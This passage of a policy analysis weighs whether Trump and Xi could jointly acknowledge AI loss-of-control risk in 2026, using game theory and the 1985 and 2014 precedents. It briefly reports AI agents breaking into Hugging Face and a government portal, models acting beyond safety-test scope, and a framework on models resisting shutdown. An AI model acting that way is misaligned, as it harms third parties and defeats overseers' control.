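Acting together helps most with the race. If the United States delays its work by *d* months and China delays by *e* months, an American lead of *L* months becomes *L* − *d* + *e* months. A six-month American delay would by itself wipe out a four-month lead, but if China delayed by three months, the United States would still be one month ahead. If both countries delayed by six months, the United States would keep its whole lead.

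Some commitments require no delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding from Shenzhen that humans should take part in all major military decisions, and he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about a narrow military rule, although armies also compete on the speed of their decisions. The same claim would be harder to make about a limit on training new models.

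A joint text would also give Beijing some protection against pressure over its capabilities, since Washington could hardly use a warning about dangerous models against China alone if the warning also covered American ones. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) mentions that models from both countries, made by Google and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, have acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Washington would probably keep its chip controls anyway, and Beijing could make loosening them a condition of signing.

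Trump would need to show that he hadn't gone soft on Beijing. Bessent seemed to be guarding against that charge when he told CNBC, in the same interview, that "we must stay ahead" and that Chinese models were dangerous. Xi would have a similar problem with nationalists who had read in state media that safety talks were a form of containment. But signing a text as equals would also support China's claim to be a leading power in AI, a benefit Trump wouldn't share.

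#### Kratsios at the United Nations

The strongest American statement against outside limits is Michael Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally and called ideological fixations on "so-called existential risk" dangers to progress, according to the automatic transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2025).

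Kratsios objected both to who would make the rules and to the idea of catastrophic risk. A joint statement by the two governments would meet his first objection, because it would give no international body power over American companies. He even left room for such a statement by praising "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" in the same speech. But it would not meet his second, because Washington would have to treat as real a danger that its own envoy had dismissed.

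China had much less to take back. Its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios and said that AI must remain under human control. He also warned that an arms race and the misuse of military AI might lead to disasters.

The Trump administration has since kept to its position. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive", though it offered to work with other countries on innovation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated the rejection and said AI governance "must be local". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* found that the United States alone had pushed back at the UN, and interpreted Kratsios as sceptical even of voluntary compacts. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States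 might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

Trump has nevertheless agreed to a dialogue with China, so in practice he distinguishes between a UN body and a bargain with one rival, though his supporters may not. He has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and a critic could easily apply that phrase to a text Xi helped write.

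Each government also has partners that might resent a deal the two powers made without them. The Associated Press reported that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, had 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Washington leads its own group on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, with Japan, Britain and Australia.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how these costs combine. Count silence as zero. A government that speaks alone gets a benefit *b*, such as a clearer mandate for the civil servants who test models. It pays a cost *r* for the rules or disruption that follow at home, and a cost *h* for the handicap abroad:

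alone = *b* − *r* − *h*

If both governments speak and act, the benefit rises to *B*. It is larger because a catastrophe could start in either country, so one government's caution removes only part of the danger. The handicap disappears, but the government pays a new cost, *c*, for dealing with its rival:

jointly = *B* − *r* − *c*

Speaking together is better than staying silent when *B* exceeds *r* + *c*. It is better than speaking alone when the extra benefit plus the avoided handicap exceeds *c*. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

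| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of speaking alone (*b*) | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit of speaking jointly (*B*) | 8 | 5 |
| Cost at home (*r*) | 4 | 2 |
| Handicap or foreign pressure when alone (*h*) | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of dealing with the rival (*c*) | 2 | 4 |
| **Result alone** | −6 | −2 |
| **Result jointly** | 2 | −1 |

With these numbers, neither government would speak alone. Washington would gain from a joint statement, but Beijing would lose slightly and refuse. If diplomats found a wording that reduced Beijing's cost of dealing with Washington from 4 to 2, Beijing would have a net gain of 1 and both would sign.

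Now suppose both sign, Washington slows its companies down, and Beijing does nothing. Washington's benefit falls back to 3 and the handicap of 5 returns, but it still loses 2 for dealing with China. Its result is 3 − 4 − 5 − 2 = −8, worse than if it had spoken alone.

If *q* is the probability that China acts on the words, Washington's expected result is 2*q* − 8(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 8, which is positive only if *q* is above 80%. An American official who thought China had a 50% chance of acting should therefore prefer silence to signing and slowing down. This threshold depends heavily on *r*, the cost at home. If *r* were 2 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 60%.

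Washington could avoid the worst result by signing a joint statement and then waiting for China to slow down first. But if Beijing did the same, neither would slow down, and the two governments would gain only the statement and perhaps a better understanding of each other's worries.

### Whether a shared warning can change the race

If the AI race is the prisoner's dilemma that Zhang and Du describe, a joint statement can do very little. Even if Xi convinced Trump that China would slow down, Trump would see a chance to win.

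But that description fits only leaders who would rather win a reckless race than share a slower one. Leaders who think the winner might lose control of its own systems most want both sides to slow down, and they race only because they expect the other side to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player's choice depends on what they believe about the other, and a joint acknowledgment can change that belief.

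So it matters a great deal whether the leaders mean what they sign. Trump did not sound like he was playing an assurance game after Shenzhen. Frudd reported that at the press conference where Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, he also told reporters, "whoever wins SI wins."

### Bargaining with Xi and with Washington

Leaders who negotiate abroad also have to satisfy people at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with their foreign counterparts and also with the legislators, officials, businesses and voters whose support they need. A leader's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the agreements that people at home would accept. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

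Trump could probably win domestic approval for a general statement that AI poses risks. He doesn't need the Senate to ratify it, most voters already worry about the danger, and his hawkish reputation makes him harder to portray as soft on China than a Democrat would be. He is much less likely to win approval for looser chip controls or a promise to regulate American companies. Republican voters generally prefer the United States to act independently on AI.

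A small win-set can help a negotiator. Trump can tell Xi that Congress would never accept a concession on chips, and Xi has to take the claim seriously. Xi can't say the same about China's legislature, because it doesn't defy him. But he still has to bargain with groups at home. Ministries and local governments have growth targets to meet, the security services guard secrets, and companies want to publish their models. He can overrule any of them, but he depends on them to carry out whatever he signs.

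Putnam also noticed that foreign pressure can help a minority at home get its way. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that neither government would have done this without the other's demands. He also thought the deal was possible only because powerful people inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were asking for.

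The scientists and lawyers who want China to set firm AI safety thresholds could point to an American signature on a joint statement when a ministry objects that caution means falling behind. American officials who test frontier models could use China's signature to answer the same objection. Neither group seems strong enough to impose a slowdown, but they might get testing standards or a working channel for incidents.

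### Who would punish a broken promise

Beijing would find an American promise easier to believe if breaking it would hurt Trump politically. James Fearon, another political scientist, developed this idea in 1994 for military crises. A leader who threatens war in public and then backs down may lose support at home. These "audience costs" make a public threat more credible than a private one, and Fearon expected them to be higher in democracies.

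The evidence is mixed. When Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge imaginary presidents, they disapproved more of one who made a threat and abandoned it than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who studied real crises, found that leaders rarely seemed to suffer much for making an empty threat, and that audiences cared more about whether the policy worked.

Acknowledging AI risk would create weaker audience costs than making a threat, because a leader who acknowledges a risk hasn't promised to do anything. If Trump agreed that AI could escape human control and then did nothing, his critics could call him reckless, but they couldn't show that he had broken his word. An unwritten agreement is even easier to abandon. VOA notes that the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so an American audience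 would have to rely on Bessent's recollection to hold Trump to it.

Xi faces no competitive election, and his government can censor reminders of what he promised. Jessica Weeks has argued that senior officials can still punish some authoritarian leaders if they can work together to remove them. That seems difficult in China, since Xi had presidential term limits abolished in 2018 and has filled the top of the Party with allies.

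Public opinion can also matter to Xi through nationalist protests. Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that Chinese leaders sometimes allow these protests to convince foreigners that they cannot back down, and sometimes prevent them to keep their options open. The government let people demonstrate after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented protests after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. On AI, a nationalist crowd would be more likely to punish Xi for giving in to Washington than for neglecting a promise about safety. His audience costs might therefore make a joint statement riskier to sign without making it much harder to break.

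Xi's words bind his bureaucracy to some extent because officials treat them as guidance. If he signed a sentence about loss of control, officials would probably repeat it in later policy documents, as they did with his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But they could repeat it for years without deciding when to stop a dangerous model.

### The 1985 statement on nuclear war

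Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that any conflict between their countries could have "catastrophic consequences" and that neither country would seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985).

Reagan had already said on his own, in April 1982, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." His government was then preparing to put new missiles in Western Europe. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes the statement as part of a change in rhetoric. The head of the government's information agency reported that Reagan's apparent understanding of the peace movement's fears had improved his image. The statement did not stop the deployment, and the missiles began to arrive the next year.

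Reagan faced stronger opposition at home when he dealt with the Soviets. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the Geneva meeting and "tried to sabotage it", as George Shultz, the secretary of state at the time, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016). Shultz had to persuade a wavering president to go, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*. The hardliners objected to meeting and negotiating, which suggests that dealing with the Soviets provoked more opposition than the statement itself did.

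Each leader then told his public a different story. Gorbachev emphasised the sentence against nuclear war and played down their sharp disagreement over Reagan's planned missile defences. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Reagan presented the summit as a victory, saying he had kept those defences and pressed Gorbachev on human rights. The shared wording was short enough that both accounts were plausible.

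Shultz called the statement the start of reducing the number of nuclear weapons. Eleven months later at Reykjavik, the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish them, according to the National Security Archive. In December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles and repeated the statement in a joint text, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*.

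Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, so he might have sought the same treaties even if the two governments had not said the sentence together. The sentence also had little effect on its own later. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, and eight months later Putin invaded Ukraine and put his nuclear forces on alert.

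The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas many officials still doubt that AI could escape control. Governments owned the weapons, while companies are developing AI to sell to the public. Reagan and Gorbachev could condemn the use of nuclear weapons without limiting their production, but an AI system might become dangerous during development. Above all, they renounced superiority in the same paragraph as that condemnation. Trump and Xi both still want to lead in AI, and Trump says the race can be won.

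### The 2014 announcement on climate change

Barack Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together in Beijing in November 2014. They called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity", an acknowledgment as strong as most advocates want for AI. Both governments stated their targets as intentions, which created no legal obligation. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and would try to peak earlier.

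The announcement answered an old American objection. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones such as China. Obama could now say that China had made a commitment too.

Republicans did not accept this. They had won control of the Senate eight days earlier, and Mitch McConnell, their Senate leader, complained that the Chinese had to do "nothing at all for 16 years" while new rules caused havoc in American states. His two objections match two rows of the table above. Reciprocity had weakened the argument that America was acting alone, but McConnell could still say that China was not really acting, and he disliked the domestic rules as much as before.

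In China, the announcement fitted what Xi already wanted. Smog had made coal unpopular in the big cities, and Chinese companies were exporting solar panels.

The joint announcement encouraged other countries to make pledges before the Paris climate conference of December 2015, and many diplomats credit it with making the Paris Agreement possible. But Beijing soon had reason to doubt that the United States would act. The Supreme Court suspended Obama's main rule on power plants in 2016, and Trump announced in 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the agreement. China kept its target, and in 2020 Xi tightened it by promising that emissions would peak before 2030.

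AI differs from climate change in ways that make a similar deal harder. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel use and satellite data, but they can't see most of what happens inside an AI laboratory. By 2014, the UN's climate panel had been assessing the science for a quarter of a century, but no comparable body of evidence exists on loss of control of AI. The two countries are also racing each other in AI, whereas neither feared that a cleaner economy would leave it permanently behind.

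In one respect, though, a joint statement on AI would be easier, because simply acknowledging the risk sets no target. Obama needed domestic rules to meet a numerical target, so opponents could attack the cost straight away.

### Political space and cheap words

Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University (not the former White House adviser David Sacks) told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible". But she said the two leaders "just need to create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to ...".

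Her idea fits Putnam's account of minorities who need help from abroad. An official in either capital who proposes a joint test of dangerous models risks being accused of helping the enemy. Once Trump and Xi have both said that the danger threatens their countries, he can present the test as carrying out his leader's policy. Sacks described the effect of invoking China in Washington in an earlier interview with Transformer: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Companies already use this tactic, and a joint statement would let safety officials use it too.

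The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also argues that defining urgent safety concerns together could help both governments keep AI under human control. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the two governments to use the May summit to build a common understanding of AI's risks and opportunities before negotiating specific outcomes.

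Sceptics answer that signing such a statement doesn't show the other side that a leader fears an AI catastrophe, because one who merely wanted a successful summit would also sign a vague sentence about risk. The German Marshall Fund complained in September that recent US-China talks had "yielded little other than frustration", though it still thought that talking could lay a foundation for the future. Even Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, admits that the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which he helped to negotiate, may sound like an easy thing to agree on.

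The objection that an acknowledgment is too easy to make to reveal much is hard to reconcile with the usual American objections to making one. If an acknowledgment would offend Trump's donors, encourage regulators and expose him to attacks from hawks, Beijing could learn something from his willingness to take that political risk. Xi risks much less with a general sentence about keeping AI under human control, because he says it regularly, so Washington should read less into it. He would reveal more by agreeing that Chinese models could also escape control.

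Sacks's claim is also easier to test than most claims about diplomacy. If a joint acknowledgment creates political space, officials on both sides should soon be doing things their superiors had previously refused to allow, such as exchanging test methods or reporting an incident while disclosure would still embarrass their government.

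## What Trump and Xi said about AI risk in 2026 and what it cost them

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and after each meeting their governments were a little further into talks about the dangers of AI. Trump had often cited China as the reason for having no guardrails, but by late November he was promising "joint guardrails" with it. If acknowledging the risk is as damaging as opponents of doing so expect, some of the damage should have started to appear.

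### How the talks began

In the spring, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and hacked an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

Trump and Xi took the first step in May, when they met in Beijing and agreed to new talks on AI safety, so the break-ins can't have been the reason. Mythos is a more likely one, though this is inferred only from the dates. The summer's incidents more likely led to the American proposal in September for a system for warning each other when something goes wrong.

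The two leaders also agreed in Beijing to create a Board of Trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The officials who handle trade were also given AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed it in New York in the week of Xi's state visit. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently does not count the 2024 Geneva talks, which took place under Biden.

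Kimmel, the former diplomat, had instead recommended keeping AI safety separate from the economic talks that cover export controls. When the same two people are responsible for both, either can ask for a concession on chips in return for one on safety. But Bessent and He were already in their eighth round of consultations, so their governments could start on AI without first creating a new forum and arguing about who should be in it.

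### The September agreement in two versions

On the morning of 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." He also wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice), according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control.

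Xi didn't openly contradict Trump, and Trump's claim about China's position had some basis, since Beijing had not asked for binding limits on the training of its own models. But a Chinese standards committee had just published Framework 3.0, which discusses models that resist shutdown and calls for research on catastrophic risk. Its publication suggests that the government wasn't content to leave AI exactly where it was.

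Two days after Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy didn't fully match. Bessent was as worried as ever about China winning the AI race, but he apparently saw no conflict between competing with China and warning it about accidents.

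Both governments announced the results on 26 September. The table compares their accounts, including what the leaders said before the announcement.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits | The same, and Xi also spoke of jointly preventing misuse and abuse |
| Incident channel | Agreed; Bessent said Washington had proposed it | Agreed |
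| Next exchange | By November | November |
| Need for new rules | Trump wanted none and said China agreed | Xi wanted AI always under human control |

Xi's words about misuse and abuse come from China's readout of the talks, as described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). They go slightly further than "risks and benefits" because they name a way AI does harm.

The two written announcements barely differ, and almost all the disagreement is in what Trump and Xi said themselves. A civil servant who has to build the incident channel can work from the written items alone, but a senator or Chinese minister who wants to know whether the two leaders believe in the danger would find a different answer in each leader's remarks.

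CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Three days after the announcement, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through a dialogue between the two governments, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

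### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue at a New York dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes at length from his prepared text, which the Treasury released. Bessent presented the AI talks alongside new boards for trade and investment, and said the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple". He also said that Trump had directed the work on AI, which gave the dialogue some protection against Republicans who might have blamed the Treasury for it.

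He described two purposes: to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times quoted him. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States. They might retaliate before anyone in Washington knew what had happened, which a quick message could prevent.

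The second purpose is easy to defend politically. Bessent could do so without saying that AI might kill large numbers of people, or even that it might get much more capable. He only had to accept that an accident can look like an attack, which the summer's break-ins had made hard to deny. China hawks could support the channel for the same reason hawks support military hotlines.

Bessent's plan to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models before release was more ambitious, because American companies take part in such reviews voluntarily and no federal law requires them to. He also said that new areas of risk management would be needed as AI advanced, and that the two countries should show "how two nations can reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

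China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he said the future was bright but the road had twists, and he urged both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences. The report led with Bessent's plans for AI.

Two days later, an editorial in the official newspaper China Daily was less gracious. It supported dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. The complaint was the same as in Geneva, but this time it came with an endorsement of the talks.

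A week after the speech, public statements had not identified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What the two leaders said on 19 and 20 November

Xi told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November to "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence" but gave no details. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was blunter that day, calling the lack of global governance for AI an "enormous risk", Daily Sabah reported.

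Trump addressed the same meeting on the 19th, before his talks with Xi. He called AI "almost completely good" but said "it's got some bad elements, and we have to be very careful in managing" them. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for the technology. He didn't explain who would manage the bad elements, or how they could do so without controls. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning about regulation with Xi's call for human control.

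The two men met later that day. According to the official Chinese account, which Global Times carried, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. He also raised trade, drug trafficking and online fraud. The account includes Trump's remarks on stable relations and Taiwan, but none on AI.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he didn't define "moderate" or "safety". That was very different from "leave it exactly where it is", and he said it only hours after telling the APEC leaders that he would let nobody control AI.

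Trump went further in Washington on the 20th. He told reporters that Xi liked the name "super intelligence", and added, "Problem is, it may be too super." He said he and Xi had therefore agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ considered this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

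Bessent told CNBC the same day about the understanding on military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in at least two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

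The two rules differ greatly. A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming drone without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second. A general who approves a machine's plan without reading it would arguably satisfy both. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supported the idea of limits but warned that unless they were clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, according to VOA. The two governments have not said how the understanding would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

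Most of the stronger claims about these meetings rest on what one man said afterwards.

| Claim | Who made it | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments will hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel | Both governments, September | Parallel texts |
| China also wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Trump, 24 September | None reported |
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi, September and November | Chinese accounts only |
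| Both leaders want "moderate regulations" | Trump, 19 November | None reported |
| They will create "joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | None reported |
| Humans must take part in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | None, according to VOA |

Trump was in the room and Bessent was on the trip, so they are in a position to know. They also had reason to report a result, since KJZZ judged that the trip had produced few tangible ones. The official Chinese account doesn't mention military AI. That omission isn't a denial, and Beijing may have preferred not to publicize a promise about its armed forces. Until a Chinese official confirms the understanding, though, American commanders would be unwise to rely on it.

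Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that week, and the three issued a joint statement on subjects including UN reform and nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The leaders could produce a joint text when they wanted one, but AI isn't among the topics the newspaper lists. A third signatory would have made an AI passage harder to agree on, and Trump and Xi may never have tried to write one.

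### What it cost Trump

About ten weeks passed between the first AI dialogue and early December. That is enough time for a senator to write a letter, but Congress rarely passes a law that quickly, and the next congressional elections are two years away. Trump also said nothing as grave as the opponents of acknowledgment fear. He spoke of "bad elements" and of a technology that "may be too super", but never of mass death. His statements are therefore evidence only about the political damage from a vague admission made beside a rival, and a more alarming one could do much more damage.

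#### Pressure for rules

The clearest sign of pressure for regulation came before Trump had admitted anything. On 23 September, the day before the White House summit, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to him about press reports that he would discuss AI with Xi. They supported the talks and asked for a formal agreement on "guardrails and global standards for the development, testing, and use of AI", with technical means of verifying that each side complied. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter at length.

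The letter supports part of the fear about regulation. A planned conversation with Xi was enough to give 17 senators an occasion to ask for rules, and the kind of agreement they described would have bound American developers. But they based their case on "safety incidents" while Trump was dismissing the danger, so his refusal to acknowledge it had not prevented the request. They also reversed the usual race argument by claiming that protecting American leadership in AI would require international cooperation.

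Two steps toward regulation in November were not responses to the summit. Lori Trahan published her plan for stricter federal rules on the 19th, the day before Trump announced joint guardrails. Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause when she reposted Alexandr Wang's essay. Someone may still quote "we both want regulations" in the findings of a bill.

Trump moved further than any of them. In eight weeks he went from wanting no new guardrails to announcing some. Xi or Trump's own officials may have persuaded him, but he also had domestic reasons. KJZZ reports that he was facing growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and his party had just lost the midterms. With so many possible causes, his change of position is poor evidence that talking to China makes a president regulate.

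#### The race with China

As far as anyone has reported, nothing Trump or Bessent said in November slowed an American company. The administration was trying to speed them up. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump promised to keep promoting data centres and to stop American companies from building them abroad. He wanted to sell China only "older chips" and said he could accept selling none, though he said China would then make its own.

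Ten weeks is too short to detect a change in the speed of AI research, so a small delay might have gone unnoticed. Still, in November Washington combined talk of danger with tighter chip controls and more building at home, although according to the race argument such talk will make Washington hesitate.

#### Looking soft on Beijing

How much this hurt Trump with China hawks is the hardest effect to judge, because he also gave them something they liked that week. The rule of 16 November on remote access to chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it. Hawks who had disliked the guardrails could still believe that Trump was being firm on the issues that mattered. It is unclear whether they would have been as patient without the chip rule.

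Appearing friendly to Beijing had also become politically riskier that month for a reason unrelated to AI safety. KJZZ reported a backlash against Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over their ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the changing mood in Washington, the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the truce between the two countries.

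At least one official known for toughness on China defended dealing with Xi. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official and a main author of Trump's defence strategies, said on 1 December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". He called the leaders' regular meetings worthwhile but insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region. The Korea Times' report of his remarks doesn't mention AI, so he may have had unstated reservations about the guardrails.

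#### The companies

Some of the largest AI companies had asked for more than Trump offered. The day before the September summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building a global alert system and ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

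Bessent's incident channel resembles the last and easiest part of what they wanted. It's hard to see why either company would punish Trump for it.

Other technology leaders were less enthusiastic about the safety agenda. Roytburg cites Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as evidence that the industry was not united behind the two chief executives. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that his team first tried to use closed American models to defend itself against attacking OpenAI agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. He thought the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. An investor who agrees might object more to guardrails written by Trump and Xi than to anything either said about risk.

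All these executives spoke before Trump announced the guardrails, and their statements don't show how the donors who funded the campaign against strict AI laws would react. Greg Brockman, one of the biggest donors, is president of OpenAI, whose chief executive was asking the UN for rules. The donors had no details to react to in November, and they are more likely to object to an actual rule than to the word "guardrails".

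### What it cost Xi

Xi risked less because he said nothing new. He had already called for human control of AI in Shanghai in July, and Chinese officials had been repeating the idea in policy documents. Investors and mayors who heard it again in Shenzhen had no reason to change their plans. The expected damage to Beijing's growth targets would come from a change of priorities, which Xi did not announce.

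Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were one of Xi's top requests in September. Two months later the controls were tighter, and the Treasury, which runs the AI dialogue with Beijing, had helped write them, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

A Chinese official who always thought the safety talks were a trap could cite this episode as strong evidence. But the Commerce Department didn't justify the rule by pointing to Xi's remarks about AI. The episode does show that friendly talk about shared dangers has not gotten Beijing any relief on chips so far.

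Chinese commentators complained about Washington. He Weiwen, of a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that the two countries had to manage the dispute over the chip rule and that the United States should take concrete steps to repair the damage. In the same article, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted officials on both sides to put the leaders' understandings into practice. Neither suggested that Xi had conceded too much. They wouldn't have said so in a Party newspaper even if they thought it, so the lack of published criticism is very weak evidence that he suffered no political damage at home.

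On 24 November, the business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article arguing that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. The article's publication five days after the summit suggests that the authorities did not regard the subject as closed or too sensitive.

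Xi also benefited somewhat abroad. His words at the White House resembled those used in the Security Council the day before, where the scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control" and Pakistan's foreign minister gave priority to human judgment. Roytburg thought this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, also told the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". So Xi could talk about risk among governments that already shared his objection to chip controls.

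### Since 20 November

The September texts promised another round of the dialogue by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. No other outlet seems to have reported that date, and neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting by 4 December.

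The officials may have met quietly or postponed the round. They may also have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. That last explanation is less likely, because several days after the summit Caixin still described the next round as set for November.

The Chinese government can announce such meetings promptly. A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry described the talks the next day, A News reported. The two militaries also kept meeting, in Washington at the start of November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times. Given these reports, the silence about the AI round is a mild reason to doubt that it went ahead.

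A trade dispute could still disrupt the AI talks. In late November the Trump administration announced new tariffs on countries it accuses of having too much industrial capacity. The rate on Chinese goods would apparently rise to 40% if the two governments let their trade truce expire on 10 January, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation a false narrative but asked for negotiations. Because Bessent and He Lifeng conduct the AI talks within the trade consultations, a collapse of the truce might end both sets of talks, even if neither government changes its mind about AI.

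Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then their officials will have had about a month to define "joint guardrails".

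## Wordings that both governments can accept

Anyone drafting a statement on "joint guardrails" for Trump and Xi to announce in Miami in December would know roughly which words to avoid. American officials worry about language that could justify regulation or slow their companies down, while Chinese officials worry about language that could disrupt growth or give Washington another reason to restrict chips.

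These worries suggest four tests for any wording:

1. Does it name loss of control?
2. Does it imply domestic rules?
3. Does it imply slowing down?
4. Does it support restrictions on China?

People who want an acknowledgment hope the answer to the first question is yes, while officials who have to defend the text at home would prefer that the other answers be no. Few diplomatic sentences strictly require a law or a delay, so "imply" here means that advocates or opponents could plausibly cite the sentence as requiring one.

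### Six wordings compared

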